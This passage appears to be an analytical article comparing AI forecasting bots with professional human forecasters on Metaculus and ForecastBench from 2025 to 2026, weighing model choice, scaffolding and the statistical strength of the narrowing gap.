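The comparison was uneven, however, because most outside bot makers had avoided o1 and o3 because of their cost. The results show that a simple bot using an expensive model could beat elaborate bots using cheaper ones. As Metaculus acknowledged in Q1, they are little help in estimating how much good scaffolding would have improved the expensive model.

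The Q2 winner, Panshul42, was one of the few outside bots that used o3, together with other models. It searched the web in six or seven steps and wrote two reports on each question, one on how often similar events had happened and one on the particulars of the case. It then combined five forecasts from three models. It scored 5,899 points in total against 5,131 for the simple o3 bot, a difference well within the margin of error.

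The clearest exception to the rule that models mattered more was twsummerbot, written by a hobbyist with professional software experience. In Q1 2025 it used only GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini and finished 8th, while Metaculus's own GPT-4o bot finished 44th. It averaged 5.5 points per question and the Metaculus bot averaged −5.5, and their confidence intervals did not overlap. The hobbyist's bot called a model 50 to 100 times per question and let the model choose which tools to use. Metaculus could not tell which of these features explained the higher score.

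An 11-point gain from scaffolding is large compared with the 5-point gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview in Q4. Pgodzinai is another counterexample. It won that season by a wide margin without using o1-preview, the strongest model Metaculus tested. It ran GPT-4o three times and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet five times, dropped the two most extreme answers and averaged the other six.

But most scaffolding did not produce gains like these. In both 2025 seasons, Metaculus found few outside bots that clearly beat its own bot on the same model. TomL2bot came closest in Q2. It finished 8th with Gemini 2.5 Pro while the Metaculus version finished 18th, though their margins of error overlapped. Its maker, who had written the original Metac Bot prompts while working at Metaculus, capped the forecasts to limit the damage from overconfidence.

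Among 19 bot makers surveyed after Q2, those who combined several forecasts scored about 1,800 points more than those who did not, after an adjustment for missed questions (95% interval roughly 1,000 to 2,600). The hours a maker spent on a bot correlated only weakly with its score (0.20). The survey covered only prize winners and cannot show that combining forecasts caused the higher scores.

### An outside study on 2024 questions

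Janna Lu's *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (July 2025) tested 12 models on Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024, giving each the same prompt and news summaries. On the main set of 334 binary questions, o3 had an average Brier score of 0.135, GPT-4o 0.188, and GPT-4o mini 0.274, which is worse than always saying 50%. These differences agree with Metaculus's finding that the choice of model mattered a great deal.

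Prompts mattered too. When Lu asked the models to write a script in which two famous forecasters discuss the outcome, o3's score worsened to 0.199, slightly behind GPT-4o with the ordinary prompt. This fits what Metaculus suggested about its own results, that bad prompts may be far more common than good ones.

The study's main conclusion, that experts were still far ahead, is less secure because Lu compares the experts' median score across questions with o3's average. The experts were ten forecasters whom Metaculus had paid to answer some of the questions. Their median was 0.0225, which corresponds to giving 85% to the correct answer, and o3's average was 0.135. But the median doesn't reflect how badly the experts did on their worst questions. Their average was 0.157, which is worse than o3's.

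That doesn't show that o3 was ahead either, because the experts had answered only 157 of the 334 questions, and those may have been harder than the rest. On a second set, from the last months of 2024, the experts averaged 0.122 over 41 questions and the best model, o3-pro, averaged 0.131 over 130. The experts' standard error alone was 0.031, far larger than the 0.009 difference.

Lu's test was also a backtest, since OpenAI released o3 only in April 2025. Lu limited the risk of leaked answers by filtering news by date and, for the second set, by collecting it on the day each question opened. The live tournament offers a cleaner comparison. In Q2 2025, the o3 bot scored below all ten Pros on the same questions.

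## Autumn 2025 to December 2026: the gap narrows

Metaculus published no comparison with the Pros for Fall 2025, but that season gave the first clear evidence that elaborate bots were starting to outscore simple ones. Metaculus reports that the five best scaffolded bots running OpenAI's GPT-5 beat a plain GPT-5 bot by 5 to 11 peer-score points per question. The best plain Metac Bot finished 14th of 134, while in Q2 a plain Metac Bot had finished second. A modified Metac Bot, which let the model run its own series of searches, came 10th.

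The range of 5 to 11 points probably overstates what scaffolding usually adds. Metaculus chose the five bots because they had done well, so some of their lead is likely to be luck.

### What the Fall 2025 winners did

After the season, 39 bot makers answered a survey, including 29 who had won prizes. By then, 34 of the 39 used a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available. grace_mclain (2026) concludes in *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* that scaffolding matters much more once everybody uses such a model.

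Winners used an average of 1.75 research sources and called a language model about 28 times per question, compared with 1.00 source and 7 calls for other entrants. About a third of the winners, but none of the other entrants, had their bots look up similar questions that had already resolved. Among the winners, those who set a maximum and minimum for their bots' forecasts tended to score higher, as did those who calculated base rates, or how often similar events had happened before.

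These are correlations in a small group. A maker who pays for 28 model calls per question may also be more skilled or more careful, and the survey cannot separate the effect of the calls from that of skill or care. Most of the correlations weakened or disappeared in the next survey, which was a partial check on them. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, which covers Spring 2026, compared 33 features of up to 42 bots with their average scores.

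| Practice | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capping forecasts | +0.48 (winners only) | −0.03 |
| Calculating base rates | +0.38 (winners only) | +0.02 |
| Number of research sources | +0.42 | +0.19 |
| Hours spent on the bot | +0.08 | +0.32 |
| Looking up similar questions | 34% of winners, 0% of others | +0.34 |
| Combining several forecasts | 86% of winners | −0.19 |

None of the 33 correlations was significant after Metaculus corrected for the number of tests. Four had p-values below 0.05, and chance alone would produce one or two. The largest correlation, 0.42, was for using GPT-5.4 to make the final forecast. The Fall figures use total scores and the Spring figures use average scores, so the Spring analysis was not a strict replication. Even so, bot makers have little reason to expect capping alone to help much.

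### The outlook in May 2026

In May 2026 Metaculus still described the Pros as ahead "by a large margin". It also projected that plain bots with a single prompt would pass the Pros around June 2027. The best plain bot trailed by about 16 peer-score points, and frontier models were gaining about 0.9 points a month, so the gap would take about 18 months to close. At that rate, good scaffolding improved scores about as much as nine months of model progress.

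Metaculus called this a naive extrapolation. Progress could speed up or level off, the Pros use language models too, and scaffolding could bring the date forward.

The "large margin" was also an old result by then, covering the four seasons that had ended in June 2025. The bots and the Pros had already made all their Spring 2026 forecasts, but Metaculus did not publish that comparison until September.

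### Spring 2026: near parity

Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, published on 2 September 2026, reports that the bot team scored −1.25 against the Pros on 99 questions, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37 and a one-sided p-value of 0.247. The bot team had scored −20.03 in Q2 2025.

The bots improved on every type of question between Q2 and Spring. Their score rose from −14.8 to −2.51 on binary questions, from −32.9 to −5.02 on multiple-choice ones and from −23.2 to +3.47 on numeric ones. The samples are small, especially the nine multiple-choice questions. Spring had fewer multiple-choice questions, the bots' weakest type, but this had little effect on their average Spring score, which would be about −1.6 with the Q2 mix of question types.

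The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, or about 63 of the 99. This majority was statistically significant, since a split this lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time if each question were a coin toss. Their average lead was not significant. Metaculus explains that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

A forecaster can win most questions and still be worse overall. Suppose each event has an 80% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 90% while another says 80%. The first wins by 12 points when the event happens, which is four times out of five, and loses by 69 points when it doesn't. On average, the first forecaster is about 4 points behind per question. The 64% is therefore weak evidence that the Pros were better, since their forecasts may only have been more extreme.

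### Individual Pros and the size of the bot team

Nine of the ten Pros ranked above every individual bot in Spring. GreeneiBot2, which won the bot tournament, and Preseen-Atlas, made by the forecasting company Preseen, placed just ahead of the tenth Pro. Another Preseen bot, Preseen-Chestnut, averaged 23.2 points, a higher average than six of the Pros, but it answered only 71 questions and placed 15th. The best Pro averaged 25.3 points and GreeneiBot2 averaged 20.5, but their margins of error are wide enough to overlap.

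Nearly every Pro beat every bot, yet the Pro team and the bot team were almost level, possibly because the bots gained more from being combined. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while Metaculus found that teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The Pros confer, so they may make similar errors, which taking the median cannot cancel out.

Adding bots improved the bot team up to ten members. Beyond that its performance declined, levelling off at about 50 members. In Summer 2026, teams of 30 or more also did worse than the top ten. The weaker bots evidently added more error to the combined forecast than they corrected in the stronger bots' forecasts.

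### Summer 2026: a closer score but a wider margin

On 1 December 2026, Wilson reported a score of −0.26 for the Summer season, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. The change from Spring was not statistically significant (p = 0.784). In Summer, only four of the ten Pros beat every bot, and six placed in the top ten.

| | Q2 2025 | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head score | −20.03 | −1.25 | −0.26 |
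| 95% interval | −28.63 to −11.41 | −4.87 to 2.37 | about −6.5 to 6 (calculated from the p-value) |
| Pros ahead of every bot | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Pros in the individual top ten | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Bots entered | 96 | 173 | 274 |

The fall from nine Pros to four may exaggerate the bots' progress. With a hundred more bots competing, a few were more likely to outscore a Pro by luck.

If the teams were equally good, a gap of at least 0.26 points in either direction would occur in about 94 of 100 seasons. But, as in Spring, the result is also compatible with a real advantage for either side. The Summer score is closer to zero than the Spring score but less precise, because the p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 in Spring.

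An independent calculation that combines the two seasons, weighted by precision, gives the bots a score of about −1.0, with an interval from −4.1 to 2.1. These figures make a Pro lead of 10 points, like those of 2024, very unlikely, but a lead of 3 points is quite possible. The Pros led in both seasons, which would happen one time in four if the two teams were equally good.

A lead of about one point would be very hard to confirm. By an independent estimate, detecting a gap of 1.25 points with a 5% two-sided test would require roughly 1,650 shared questions. At three seasons a year, Metaculus would need more than five years to collect that many.

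### Whether the gap really narrowed

The evidence is much stronger for the change from Q2 2025 to Spring 2026 than for the remaining lead. An independent calculation from the two published intervals gives a rise of 18.8 points with a standard error of 4.7. Chance alone would very rarely produce a rise of about four standard errors.

The calculation does not allow for changes in the questions and the entrants. Scores on individual questions also varied much less in Spring, with a standard deviation of about 18 points instead of 42, possibly because the questions were easier. Easier questions are unlikely to explain most of the change in the gap, though, because they would probably have shrunk the gap and the variation by similar proportions. Instead, the gap fell from about half a standard deviation to less than a tenth of one.

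### Newer models, better scaffolding or stronger entrants

If Metaculus's estimates are right, model progress and scaffolding would explain most of the rise. At 0.9 points a month, better models would add roughly 8 points over the nine months or so between the two seasons. Scaffolding would add another 5 to 11.

Results from the Metac Bots suggest a smaller gain from newer models, at least when the scaffolding is simple. In Spring, the plain bot running GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points against the other Metac Bots, while the one running o3, the best plain bot of Q2 2025, averaged 8.5. The margins of error overlap. How long the model reasoned seems to have mattered more. At its standard reasoning setting, GPT-5.1 averaged 4.6 points instead of 11.3, and the bot set to reason more did better in all eight pairs that Metaculus tested (one-sided p = 0.004).

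Search services made no clear difference. Among the eleven bots running DeepSeek-R1, the best, which used Perplexity, averaged 3.5 points, and the one using AskNews averaged 3.2.

Metaculus sees the declining rank of its own bots as evidence that scaffolding now helps. Spring was the first season in which no Metac Bot reached the top ten, and the best one came 18th. But Metaculus leaves its bots unchanged all season, while outside makers can switch to new models. The ten best outside entrants who answered the Spring survey all used GPT-5.2 or later, and nine used GPT-5.4. Newer models may explain part of their lead over the Metac Bots. The Fall comparison is fairer because both sides ran GPT-5.

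Some bots had come to do far more than send a model a single prompt. GreeneiBot2, according to its maker, runs several kinds of research in parallel, including two in-depth research services, and gives a model screenshots of the web pages that will decide a question. It then combines several runs. Metaculus repeats this description without claiming that any part of it explains the bot's success.

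The field also grew, from 54 bots entered by outside makers in Q2 2025 to 111 in Spring 2026. The best ten of 111 should be better than the best ten of 54 even if the typical bot has not improved. Forecasting companies such as Preseen and Mantic were among the leading entrants, but hobbyists made seven of the top ten bots, so the narrowing was probably not due mainly to companies with large budgets.

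The three explanations overlap. A model that can plan its own research gains more from software that lets it do so, and such models and software both attract better entrants. The published results don't rule out any of the three, but they are evidence against the idea that a better model alone, run with the old prompt, closed the gap.

### Bots in the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup for human users is another live test. Metaculus's plain bots have done well there against the whole field but less well against committed forecasters.

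| Cup | Model | Place among all | Place among those who answered over 75% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Fall 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

The bots finished in the lower half of the committed group each time. More elaborate bots have done better. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that Preseen came third in the Spring 2026 Cup. In the interim standings on 20 August, a bot called laertes, which had been on the Spring bot team, led the Summer Cup, and AI held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen but compares such results to exhibition matches and does not treat them as proof that AI equals human forecasters.

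In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written in November, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) made the stronger claim that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best humans on traditional questions, citing ForecastBench and an *Economist* report on the Metaculus Cup. The 2026 comparisons with the Pros are consistent with "equal" but do not support "beat". A high place in one Cup is also weaker evidence than a comparison between teams chosen beforehand.

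### ForecastBench and Good Judgment's objections

ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, runs it. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that the superforecasters were still modestly ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 compared with 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5 (lower is better).

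By July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute had changed its view and published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (one-sided p = 0.41), as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind (p between 0.14 and 0.16). Cassi's system was also the first named entrant to score higher than the superforecasters' median on market questions. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, published in October, Harford (2026) gave the scores as 68.9 for superforecasters and 68.8 for the best AI, on a scale where always saying 50% earns 50 and perfection earns 100.

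The main weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions from those the AI systems are answering. The institute adjusts for difficulty but concedes that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

Good Judgment made this its first objection in July 2026. It added that those forecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated, whereas its own superforecasters discuss questions and revise their forecasts. It also objected to the choice of questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. That counts as a market question, but a sports database can settle it, and few decision-makers need the answer.

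Its remaining objection was that forecasters might be copying market prices. *The copier line*, a later analysis, gives this some support. Of 527 forecasters on the benchmark, 442 scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it. A high score on those questions may therefore reflect little independent judgment, though the result does not prove copying, because market prices are hard to beat.

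Good Judgment also quoted Metaculus's statement that the Pros led "by a large margin". The quotation was accurate, but the Spring results, published about six weeks later, showed a margin of 1.25 points. The two sides were nearly level even though the Metaculus tournament avoids the problems Good Judgment raised about the human baseline, since the Pros answer the same new questions as the bots and can confer and update their forecasts.

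However, one tournament result is a reason for caution about ForecastBench. A bot named cassi, apparently from the same company, entered in Spring 2026 and ranked below all ten Pros on the shared questions. It averaged 17.4 points, but the interval was wide (9.7 to 25.2) and included the averages of nine of the ten Pros.
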